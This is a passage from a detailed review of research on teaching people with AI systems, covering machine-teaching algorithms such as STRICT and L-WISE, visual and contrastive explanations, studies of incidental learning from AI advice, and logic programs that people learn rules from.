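The numbers in this example are invented. Learners may be using one of three rules to tell butterflies from moths. Going by the antennae is always right, going by colour (colourful means butterfly) is wrong on 40% of images, and going by size (large means butterfly) is wrong on 20%. Each rule starts with a weight of 1/3, so the expected error is 20%. The teacher can show one of three moths. With α = 2, a confident mistake multiplies a rule's weight by 0.1, and a very narrow mistake multiplies it by 0.5.

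| Moth shown | Weight of colour rule | Weight of size rule | STRICT's score | Expected error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividly coloured, small | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| Dull, very large | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.06 | 20.0% |
| Slightly colourful, slightly large | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.10 | 15.0% |

Showing the vividly coloured moth lowers the weight of the colour rule by 0.3. That rule has an error rate of 0.4, so the moth scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and STRICT chooses it. A teacher that assumed perfect learners would choose the slightly colourful, slightly large moth because it contradicts both wrong rules, but people can easily dismiss a borderline case. Singla and colleagues saw the same difference in simulations. The classical teacher began with difficult images, while STRICT began with easy ones and moved on to harder ones without any instruction to do so.

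The very large moth has a score of 0.06 but leaves the expected error at 20%, because learners who abandon the size rule are as likely to switch to the colour rule as to the antennae. STRICT's score is therefore only a substitute for the actual reduction in error. It is useful because an image adds less to the score when shown later, which allows Singla and colleagues to prove that picking images one at a time works nearly as well as planning the whole set. The very large moth is the best choice for the second image, where it lowers the expected error to 5%.

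### Three tests with online workers

The proof applies to the simulated kind of learner, so Singla and colleagues also tested STRICT on Mechanical Turk. The three tasks were to classify drawings of two fictional insects, classify photographs of butterflies and moths, and recognise the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker among similar species. For butterflies and moths, they estimated people's hypotheses by asking 60 workers to label 160 images. A statistical method then arranged the images on a plane and fitted a straight line to each worker's answers to represent that worker's hypothesis. The teacher used 15 of these lines and the line that best separated the true classes.

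The 1,600 workers were split into groups that differed in the teaching method and the number of teaching images. Afterwards they classified 10 to 16 new images without feedback. On all three tasks, workers taught with STRICT did significantly better than workers who had no teaching. But the untaught workers had also had no practice, so the fairer comparison is with workers who learned from randomly chosen images. STRICT's advantage over random images was borderline significant for the insects (p = 0.05) and just short of significant for the woodpeckers (p = 0.07). Singla and colleagues report no such test for the butterflies. Most of what people learned may therefore have come from practice with feedback rather than from the choice of images.

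The teaching sets also left out every image that the target rule misclassified. This guarantees that the rule classifies every teaching image correctly, but learners see none of the exceptions during teaching that they will meet later.

### Adding arrows and heatmaps

A learner who guesses wrong and is told only "moth" still has to work out which part of the image mattered. Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, therefore split each hypothesis into an attention part, which selects the features to inspect, and a decision part, which turns those features into an answer. An explanation corrects the learner's attention directly, rather than only the final answer as the true label does. They prove that on some problems the best teaching with labels alone is arbitrarily worse than the best teaching with explanations.

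Chen and colleagues' algorithm, NOTES, chooses images much as STRICT does and explains them with arrows pointing to one or more features. Online workers learned five distinctions, two with artificial images and three between similar birds, such as two species of gull. They saw 5 to 12 teaching images and then 12 test images without feedback, with about 30 people for each teaching strategy. The improvement was smaller than with simulated learners. Chen and colleagues point out that NOTES finished in the top two on every task, but each task compared only three strategies. If the strategies were equally good, a given strategy would have about a 13% chance of finishing in the top two on all five tasks.

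Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, explained visual categories to learners with heatmaps of a neural network's attributions for the correct class. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, prioritises teaching images that are typical of their class and have a concentrated heatmap, on the assumption that learners give up wrong hypotheses more readily after seeing them. Learners classified 20 teaching images. After each answer, groups with explanations saw the image and its heatmap alternate every half second. All learners then classified 20 random test images without heatmaps or feedback. About 40 online workers took part for each combination of dataset and teaching strategy.

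| Teaching images and feedback | Five butterfly species | Three retinal conditions | Three Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, label only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, label and heatmap | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Images chosen by STRICT, label only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Images chosen by EXPLAIN, label and heatmap | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

These scores measure unaided accuracy on new items, and the first row shows a control group that only practised. Random variation in the answers alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of about 2.4 points, and variation between people makes it larger. The 3-point gain on butterflies is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but the 21-point gain on retinal scans is far too large to be due to chance. The retinal images were well aligned and had no distracting backgrounds, which Mac Aodha and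 colleagues say helped the heatmaps pick out the signs of disease.

On the Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did slightly worse than random images without explanations. Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw the same sequence of images. The fourth was an unusual version of the character they had just seen, and nearly all of them got it wrong. Random selection gives each learner a different sequence, so one bad choice affects fewer learners. An adaptive teacher could have changed the later images in response to these mistakes, but Chen, Singla and colleagues note in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that most machine teaching algorithms work in a batch setting, where this is impossible.

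Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the network's representation was the cause. They had 51 workers group the characters by appearance, built a new arrangement of the images from these groupings, and scored the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. With both changes, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 65.4%. This fits the finding that teaching works better when teacher and learner judge similarity in the same way. But when STRICT used the new arrangement, accuracy rose only from 51.9% to 53.1%. The hand-scored heatmaps may therefore have mattered more than the arrangement, or the new sequence may have avoided the unlucky fourth image.

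### Swapping part of one bird for part of another

A heatmap shows which regions support one answer, but two similar species may share most of those regions. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, instead look for a small change that would make the network name the other species. Their network divides a photograph into a 7×7 grid and represents each cell with 512 numbers. To explain why a bird is a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, the program works as follows:

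1. Take a photograph that the network classifies as a red-faced cormorant.
2. Copy the numbers from one of its cells into one cell of the auklet photograph, and let the rest of the network recompute the answer.
3. Try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, and keep the swap that raises the cormorant's probability most.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the network's answer changes.

Changing the answer took an average of 7.4 swaps when the other species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar one. For the auklet and the cormorant, the best swap replaces the auklet's beak with the cormorant's. The explanation marks the swapped region in both photographs, so the learner can see that the auklet would look more like a cormorant if its beak looked like the one in the second photograph.

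In the teaching experiment, 26 graduate students in machine learning learned to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session covered one pair, which the students knew only as Alpha and Bravo. They classified nine training photographs with an example of each species beside them, then five test photographs from memory. After a wrong answer in training, one group was told only that the answer was wrong, another also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, and the third saw the marked regions in the two photographs.

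Test accuracy was 71.1% after practice without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with counterfactual explanations. The 7.7-point gain over practice alone reached a confidence level of only 87%, so a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if counterfactual explanations had no effect. The advantage over Grad-CAM reached only 51%, which is too low to count as evidence of a difference. Nine people without a background in machine learning also did better with counterfactual explanations (72.4% against 61.7%), but the group is too small for a firm conclusion. Students also received little teaching because they saw explanations only after mistakes, so someone who was right about six of the nine training birds saw three explanations.

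### Changing the training images themselves

Goyal and colleagues copied regions from real photographs because changing individual pixels to raise a network's score is unlikely to give an interpretable result. Ordinary networks respond to pixel patterns that mean little to people. But if a network has been trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to images, altering an image to raise the network's score for a class can also make the image look more like that class to people.

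Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used these "robustified" networks for teaching in *L-WISE*. They first tested the networks on photographs of familiar animals, which people saw for 17 milliseconds. Altering the photographs to increase the network's score for the correct animal raised people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%, while standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect. The score also helped predict which unaltered photographs people would misidentify.

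L-WISE uses the score both to choose training images and to alter them. Early in training, learners see images that the network classifies easily, altered to exaggerate the features of the correct class. The images then become harder and the alterations weaker, and the last two of the eight training blocks use ordinary images. Online participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign from precancerous colon tissue. They answered 128 training questions with feedback, then 40 test questions on new, unaltered images without feedback.

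The design meets most of the requirements for measuring a learning gain. Talbot and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, gave the control group the same number of questions with the same feedback, and mostly replaced the category names with random Greek ones so that everyone would have to guess at first. The L-WISE group spent 20% to 23% less time on training, so extra study time cannot explain its better results.

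The paper reports gains of 33% to 72%, but these are relative to how far the control group scored above chance. For moths, the control group scored 47% and the L-WISE group 60%, where guessing would give 25%. The margin above chance grew by more than half, from 22 to 35 points, but this report measures the learning gain as the difference between the two groups' scores, which is 13 percentage points. For skin lesions it is 9 points. The team also tested parts of the method separately to find out which ones mattered.

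| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, strongest changes first | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Selected and altered, in order (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Altered images worked better when the strongest changes came first. In shuffled order, they did not significantly improve accuracy on skin lesions. Selecting easier images worked at least as well when they were shuffled, even though STRICT's easy-to-hard order had seemed to be one of its strengths. The full method did not improve accuracy significantly more than altered images in order or selected images in shuffled order. A teacher could therefore get most of the benefit by selecting easier images, without altering them.

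The confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if every answer had come from a different person. If the significance tests make the same assumption, the weaker results are less certain than they appear, especially the one for colon tissue (p = 0.023).

Newer image generators can produce a whole counterfactual image. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, made such images of butterflies, retinas and black holes. In one pair of butterflies, they note that the viceroy has an extra line, a smaller head with fewer dots, and dots that look more like scales. They report that people in their user studies learned to tell similar classes apart significantly better with these images than with traditional approaches. A learner who sees the two butterflies side by side doesn't have to work out what a highlighted region is supposed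 to show. But the generator may also change details that just happened to be common in the training photographs, and a beginner can't tell these from reliable signs.

### Should people look where the model looks?

Teaching with heatmaps, region swaps or altered images depends on the assumption that people should look at whatever drives a model's classification. The best support comes from Mac Aodha and colleagues' experiment, in which two groups learned from random images, one with heatmaps and one without. Adding heatmaps raised unaided accuracy by about 12 percentage points for both retinal scans and Chinese characters. Some of this gain could have come from looking longer, since learners could take as much time as they liked after each answer, with a minimum of two seconds. A group with irrelevant heatmaps, like the one in Colin and colleagues' study, would have shown how much of the gain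 came from looking longer.

The features that the models highlight also provide some support. The butterfly heatmaps highlight the band on the viceroy's wing, which naturalists use to identify the species, and 97% of the regions selected by Goyal and colleagues' method were on the bird, not in the background. But a model can also rely on the background, and people who learned from a heatmap of Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf classifier would have learned to look for snow.

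Even when a region is on the bird, it may lead people to compare the wrong parts. The method matched the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case it replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, perhaps because this made the whole shape resemble a bird facing the other way. The swap changes the network's answer, so it correctly explains the network, but it is useless for teaching people to identify the bird.

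People also have to be able to see the difference. Chen and colleagues found that learners had trouble noticing the small differences in size that separated the fictional insects, and an arrow pointing to the right body part does not make those differences larger. L-WISE has an advantage because it exaggerates the feature itself, for example by enlarging the wing spots that distinguish one of the moths.

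Exaggeration has its own risks. Strongly altered images of benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real contrast with melanoma, which often has an irregular border, but hides how varied benign moles are. The collection of skin images also consists mostly of pale skin, and melanoma tends to look different on dark skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that making an image "more like melanoma" may make it more like melanoma on pale skin, and so teach the learner that bias. A test on images from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because a learner with the same bias would score well.

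An alternative is to show learners where experts look. Talbot and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chang and others that highlighted the regions experts looked at and novices did not. The highlighting helped people match photographs of birds and flowers to the right species. A study could check the assumption directly by training some people with these regions and others with a model's heatmaps, then testing both groups without either.

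### Trainees and forgetting

Talbot and colleagues hope their method will eventually help train pathologists, radiologists and dermatologists, but their participants were novices. The learners who studied retinal scans were also online workers, although the task imitated an ophthalmologist's training. Results with novices may not carry over to trainees, who already know the obvious signs and may gain little from clearer images. In Singla and colleagues' model, a trainee's prior differs from a novice's, with most of its weight on rules that are nearly right. A teacher could estimate this prior by having trainees label a set of images and fitting a rule to each person's answers, as Singla and colleagues did for butterflies.

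All of these human experiments tested learners in the same session as the training. The timing of the test makes no difference in the model that STRICT uses, because a hypothesis that has lost weight never regains it. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) models learners whose memory decays exponentially, which gives the teacher a reason to return to mistakes that a learner has already corrected. A delayed test would be especially informative for L-WISE, because its training was easier and quicker than the control group's, and good performance during practice does not guarantee that people will remember what they learned a week later.

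## Explanations aimed at what a person is likely to get wrong

People in a teaching experiment know that they are supposed to learn something, but someone who consults an AI at work usually just wants to get the decision right. Anything they learn along the way is a by-product, which education researchers call *incidental learning*. People can follow good advice on a hundred cases, each with a true explanation, and decide well but learn almost nothing, even though they have in effect seen a hundred worked examples.

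### Advice that people follow without learning

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. The test had 24 questions, with three different questions for each of eight facts, scattered through the test. The first question about a fact measured what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third measured their unaided accuracy on new meals.

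Each experiment compared one kind of AI help with two controls, and every participant experienced all three conditions, each with different facts. In the minimal feedback control, participants learned only whether their answer was right. In the explanation feedback control, they also read the relevant fact after answering. In the first experiment, the AI help was a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, participants gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation and explanation, and could then change it. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. Participants were told that the simulated AI was right most of the time, but it was always right.

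The measure is *normalised change*, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has closed half the gap to 100%, so their normalised change is 0.5. If a person's score falls, their normalised change is the share of the original score they lost, written as a negative number.

| AI help | Change with help in view | Change on the later unaided question | Same, after minimal feedback |
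|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The last column matters because normalised change can be positive for people who learn nothing. Each person saw only two or three facts per condition, and someone with a constant 70% chance of answering correctly would average about 0.1. Subtracting the control leaves 0.02 for recommendations with explanations, −0.04 when people answered first, and 0.20 for explanations alone. Only the difference for explanations alone was significant, and it was significant again in a replication with 300 new participants.

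Explanation feedback produced learning of 0.32 to 0.35 in all three experiments. In the first, the wording was identical to the AI's explanations, so people could learn from the text. Gajos and Mamykina attribute the difference to effort, as in the study with plates of food, because people who see only a fact must work out which meal it favours. They took the idea from research on navigation. In one study, people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows for each turn, and learned more about the route.

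No experiment directly compared explanations alone with recommendations. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but the replication used only volunteers, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. Green arrows on the screen may have contributed, because they pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. The whole test took a median of six minutes, so it didn't measure retention.

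Leaving out the recommendation did no harm here because the fact is almost enough to answer the question. Anyone who reads that avocados are fatty can pick the meal with avocado. When several considerations conflict, people may read the right facts and still choose badly, so a designer may want to keep the recommendation and change the explanation.

### Predicting the mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, explain an AI's choice by contrasting it with the one a person is likely to expect. An ordinary explanation, which they call unilateral, lists everything that supports the AI's choice. But people who ask "why P?" often mean "why P and not Q?", where Q is what they expected. Philosophers call P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* covers only the points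 on which the two differ. Buçinca and colleagues predict the foil from other people's choices. Earlier systems usually took it from the model's own alternatives or asked the user for it.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and inactive. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. According to the display, many people would choose resistance training, but the AI suggests pilates. The reason given is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The unilateral explanation also covers the intensity of pilates and Natalie's liking for groups, although neither distinguishes pilates from resistance training.

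The system produces the explanation in five steps:

1. Describe how well exercise y suits person x with a list of numbers g(x, y), covering intensity, goals and preferences.
2. Score each exercise as a weighted sum, w · g(x, y), using two sets of weights. The expert weights come from 322 comparisons of exercises by a specialist in kinesiology, and the human weights from 100 choices by 20 online workers.
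3. Recommend the exercise with the highest score under the expert weights. The foil is the exercise with the highest score under the human weights, excluding the recommended one.
4. Multiply each number in g by its expert weight for both exercises, and subtract the foil's results from the recommendation's. Positive differences favour the recommendation, and negative ones favour the foil.
5. Have GPT-4 turn these differences into sentences and add everyday knowledge, such as that pilates lengthens muscles.

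Suppose that, after weighting, pilates scores 1 for muscle, 3 for flexibility and 2 for preferences, while resistance training scores 2, 0 and 2. Pilates wins by 6 to 4, and its scores differ from those of resistance training by −1, +3 and 0. The explanation therefore mentions that resistance training is better for muscle but stresses that pilates is better for flexibility, and it leaves out preferences because those scores are equal.

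The human weights are a human proxy model, like the one Hilgard's team used in training, but here they only determine which comparison to explain. Given a chosen exercise and a rejected one, they correctly predicted the choice 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All users shared one model, although the choices used to train it varied a lot from person to person.

Averaging over people also removed many of their mistakes. On 50 new characters, the human model agreed with the expert model 60% of the time, while individual workers chose the expert's answer 30% of the time. Where the two models agreed, the system showed the human model's second choice as the one "many people" would make. The foil is therefore a prediction of the most likely wrong answer, even when the human model's first choice is right. The foil also matched the expert model's second-best exercise about 63% of the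 time, so a conventional system would often have shown the same comparison.

### What people learned about exercise

The analysis included 628 online participants in five groups. Everyone chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters with their group's form of support, and then for five more without help. The AI was right about 10 of the 14. When it was wrong, it recommended a wrong exercise that people were likely to choose themselves.

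| Support for the 14 characters | Unaided accuracy afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | not applicable |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, foil is the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

After adjusting for the pre-test, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with contrastive explanations that used a predicted foil than with unilateral ones (p = 0.02), or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The predicted foil's advantages over a random foil (p = 0.09) and over the person's own answer were not significant. This is reasonable evidence that contrastive explanations can teach more than unilateral ones, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from predicting the person's mistake. A group that saw the expert model's second-best exercise as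 the foil would have tested that more directly.

The 15-point gain over people without AI is harder to interpret. The team excluded participants who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which raises those groups' averages. It also excluded anyone with a median response time under four seconds, which probably removed more people from the group that had no explanations to read. The reported statistics imply that 87 people remained in the group without AI and 125 to 146 in each of the others. If the 800 recruits were divided evenly, the group without AI lost nearly half its members. These exclusions are less of a problem for the comparison between kinds of explanation.

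While people could see the AI's help, their accuracy was 56% with predicted foils and 58% with unilateral explanations, compared with about 31% for people without AI. The better learning therefore came without a detectable drop in aided accuracy. But copying the AI every time would have given 71%. When the AI was wrong, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The foil was also wrong in those cases, so the explanation compared two wrong answers. People who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to pick the foil if it was on the screen, so naming a common mistake can make it more tempting.

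It is unclear why people learned here despite the recommendation, when Gajos and Mamykina's participants did not. The nutrition explanations were also contrastive, giving only the fact that separated the two meals. One possible reason is that each nutrition fact appeared with AI help only once, while considerations such as intensity and flexibility came up repeatedly over 14 characters.

### Carrying an explanation over to a second problem

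People who have learned how one model works may make another predictable mistake, which is to assume that a related model works the same way. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, explain the second model by showing how it differs from the first. Each explanation is a weighted sum of a case's attributes. If w₁ is the list of weights for the first model and w₂ the list for the second, then

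w₂ = A w₁ + b,

where A is a matrix and b a list of amounts to add. When the models cover different ranges of cases, such as small and large houses, b adjusts the weights and A leaves them alone. When they predict different things about the same cases, A multiplies each weight by its own scale. When they use different attributes, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other, A mixes the weights. Training fits both explanations together and penalises unnecessary changes, so that people have fewer to remember.

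In one example, the first model predicts diabetes and the second predicts heart disease. In the second model, body mass index has about the same weight as in the first, age has 1.6 times the weight, and the weight of average blood sugar is divided by 5.1 and changes sign. If the diabetes weights for age and blood sugar were 10 and 51, the heart disease weights would be 16 and −10.

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment on different predictions, with 400 online participants, and another on different attributes, with 222. The problems concerned health risks or air pollution. Everyone saw ordinary explanations for the first model. For the second model, one group saw no explanation, another saw an independent one, and a third saw a transferable one. The larger experiment also had a group that saw only the first model's explanation. For each case, participants estimated the AI's prediction without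 an explanation, revised their estimate with whatever explanation their group received, and then saw the correct output. At the end, they tried to recall the weights and how the two models were related.

Overall, people with transferable explanations gave the most accurate estimates for the second model and best understood how the two models were related. The exception was health risk with different attributes, where transferable explanations were no better than independent ones for estimating the second model's output or recalling its weights. In interviews, students who had no explanation for the second model tended to reuse the first model's weights, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

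These results concern people's understanding of the models. The paper's "decision faithfulness" measures how close an estimate came to the weighted sum's output. Nobody checked whether participants became better at judging who had heart disease. As with the husky and wolf classifier, people could understand the model better and still learn something false about the world. For example, diabetes is a well-established risk factor for heart disease, but a weighted sum can give blood sugar a negative weight when blood sugar overlaps with other attributes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading weights lead to misleading transfers.

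### Do people mind the extra thinking?

Critics often object that explanations that demand thought take time and that people dislike them. Buçinca and colleagues cite supporting evidence from earlier studies, in which making people decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice but made the experience less pleasant. Other methods of encouraging thought took longer.

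Their own experiment only partly supports the objection. People who had to answer first felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a predicted foil from the start. But people who saw a predicted foil felt freer to choose than people given unilateral explanations, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the task or how mentally demanding they found it. One reason may be that a contrastive explanation has fewer points to read.

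Wang and colleagues describe transferable explanations as more cognitively demanding, and two of the students they interviewed did not understand the matrix that linked the attributes. But the online participants did not rate these explanations as significantly harder to use. Those participants worked for a median of about 70 minutes and earned bonuses for accuracy, so everyday users might give up sooner. Following an explanation can also take more effort than doing the task, a problem that arises with the logic programs in the next section.

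The main results of these experiments do not compare how long each kind of explanation took, so the objection about time is largely untested. That objection is the more serious one for a busy doctor. A proper test would weigh the extra seconds per case against the improvement in later unaided decisions.

Ratings are also a poor guide to learning. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, learning did not correlate with how competent people felt, and it correlated very weakly and negatively with enjoyment (r = −0.09). People who relied more on wrong advice tended to score higher on a scale that included trust in the AI and willingness to use it again (r = 0.22). In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received explanations they could act on made the smallest errors and improved most between practice and test, but were not significantly more satisfied with the practice. Their average error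 fell by 0.43, only slightly more than the 0.36 without explanations.

Explanations may also help some people more than others. When Gajos and Mamykina showed explanations alone, people who enjoy effortful thinking had a normalised change of 0.39, and the others 0.26. That trait made no significant difference in the exercise task, but willingness to consider opposing views did. With predicted foils, people who scored high on this willingness reached 52% unaided and the rest 42%. With unilateral explanations, the figures were 40% and 38%, so most of the benefit of predicted foils seems to have gone to people already inclined to weigh alternatives.

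### Medical trainees and doctors

None of these experiments tested professionals on their own work. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine, though the AI help there was of a more ordinary kind. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The AI gave a probability of cancer and highlighted the relevant features of the scan. Novices who trained with this help were more accurate afterwards, even without it. In the second experiment, help with earlier cases also improved unaided accuracy on later ones.

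This seems to contradict the finding that people learn little from a recommendation with an explanation. But beginners may not know which parts of a scan to look at, and highlighting shows them where to start. Trainees also have a reason to study the explanation, unlike someone who spends a few minutes comparing two meals. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these matters.

Learning from the same AI can also lead people to make the same mistakes. AI help during training was associated with more shared errors than AI help during later diagnosis. Shared errors do not cancel out when a hospital combines several doctors' opinions.

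*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews further studies of the lasting effects of AI help. In one, medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic error in later unaided decisions, though they were slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right. A good explanation of a bad recommendation could make this worse, and Buçinca and colleagues advise showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. In another study, later unaided diagnoses differed with the form of AI support, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that accuracy alone cannot show whether people had become better at telling cases apart, since someone who simply starts to diagnose a disease more often will get more of the diseased cases right.

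The review's evidence on practising doctors is less encouraging. An observational study of colonoscopy found that after doctors had used AI routinely, they detected fewer precancerous growths without it than before. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, and the AI was used to help doctors detect growths, not to teach them how.

For doctors, Buçinca and colleagues suggest taking the foil from clinical guidelines, so that the explanation gives the reasons for departing from the standard treatment for this patient. An earlier study found that clinicians would prefer such explanations, but the exercise experiment shows that people may not learn more from the explanations they prefer.

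The best sign that such corrections can last comes from an experiment on misconceptions about psychology, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also describe. At first, a personalised conversation with an AI reduced people's misconceptions more than a textbook correction did. Two months later, both groups still held fewer misconceptions than people who had a neutral conversation with an AI. Remembering that a belief is false is easier than weighing a patient's symptoms against the risks of a treatment, so decision skills may fade faster.

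## Logic programs that people learn from

The facts about nutrition and the priorities in the exercise experiment came from human experts. Some machine-learning systems instead learn rules from examples and write them in a form people can read, so people might learn something that no expert has put into words. In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of the field, set three standards for machine learning. In *weak* machine learning, a system's predictions improve as it gets more data. In *strong* machine learning, the system also writes out what it has learned in symbols. In *ultra-strong* machine learning, people who study that output do better than people who study only the data.

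The last standard comes close to requiring a learning gain, because the comparison group has also studied examples. No one reported a system that met it until thirty years later.

### Learning a rule from examples

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that produces a short logic program. The system receives background facts, plus positive and negative examples of a relation. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

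Suppose the facts list the fathers and mothers in a large family, and the examples are pairs of relatives for whom an unnamed relation p does or doesn't hold. An ILP system might learn these rules:

- p(X, Y) if q(X, Z) and q(Z, Y)
- q(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- q(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p(John, Harry) is true, with Mary as Z. So p means "grandparent" and q means "parent". The facts mention only fathers and mothers, so the system invented q. Without q, it would need four rules for grandparents, one for each combination of father and mother, and eight for great-grandparents. With q, it needs only three rules in either case.

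Metagol, one such system, finds rules by filling in templates. One template is "P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)". Replacing P with p, and both Q and R with q, gives the first rule above. Metagol considers only rules that fit a template, which keeps the search manageable.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

To test whether people learn from such rules, researchers compare two randomly assigned groups. One group studies the machine's explanation, the other studies only examples, and both then answer new questions without looking back. The effect of the explanation is

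E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h,

where τ_ex is the average score of the group with the explanation and τ_h is that of the group without it. If the groups score 70% and 62%, E_ex is 8 percentage points. An explanation is *beneficial* if E_ex is above zero and *harmful* if it is below.

The only difference between E_ex and a learning gain is that E_ex has no pre-test, so in a small experiment one group may start out ahead by chance without anyone noticing.

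Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reported the first success in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning: Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP*. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem, in which students had to work out when two substances would react exothermically. The 43 students knew Prolog, the programming language in which such rules are usually written. Twenty-two of them first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded.

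Without the student who found the rule, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions, and 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. The other 21 students saw the rules straight away and averaged 4.33. The fairest estimate of E_ex compares the two groups on their first test, which gives 4.33 − 1.76, or about 2.6 questions out of 7. Including the excluded student would reduce this to about 2.3.

The difference is large, but it probably overstates what students learned. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would give 2.5 points on average. The students who had only examples scored less than that, perhaps because many answered "don't know" instead of guessing.

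The students may also have been able to see the rules while they answered. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of questions, Muggleton and colleagues displayed the rules again beside the questions, and they don't mention removing them in the chemistry experiment. If the rules stayed on the screen, the 4.33 figure measures how accurately students answered with the rules in view. That would show that students can apply a rule they could not discover themselves, which is useful to know, but not that they remember it.

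That earlier experiment tested what makes a rule easy to follow by asking 78 students seven questions about each of four family relations. Students who gave a relation its correct everyday name scored higher. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. But asking students to think of a name before they answered did not raise their scores, so correct naming may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it. Invented relations such as q did not help in general either, even though they make a program shorter.

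### Explanations that made players worse

The next experiment clearly tested people without the explanations in view. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, first tried to teach noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren. The team therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but people rarely notice this.

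An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a *pair*, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

| Position | Learned rule | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one | Make the move that completes a line | None detected |
| Win in two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Beneficial (p = 0.028) |
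| Win in three | Make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and you can then win in two | Harmful (p = 0.005) |

The analysis covered 58 online participants, 29 in each group, whose pre-test scores were neither very high nor very low. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then took a test on rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, both groups learned which move was right. One group also saw text and pictures, generated from the rules, that explained why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't.

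The group with explanations did better than the group without them on wins in two. On wins in three, its performance fell after training, which Ai and colleagues count as harm compared with learning unaided. Each test had only five positions of each kind, so both effects need replication. Another 13 students took part, but the main analysis included only nine of them, and just two of those were in the group without explanations, which is far too few to confirm either effect.

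Thirty other online participants described their strategies afterwards. The full rule for winning in three moves has four conditions on the number of pairs, and these participants rarely described more than one correctly. Knowing part of a rule can be worse than not knowing it at all, because a player who remembers only "make a pair" may keep making pairs that the opponent easily blocks, instead of looking at the board as they did before.

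### When is a rule worth learning?

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and following it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. They call these limits the "cognitive window".

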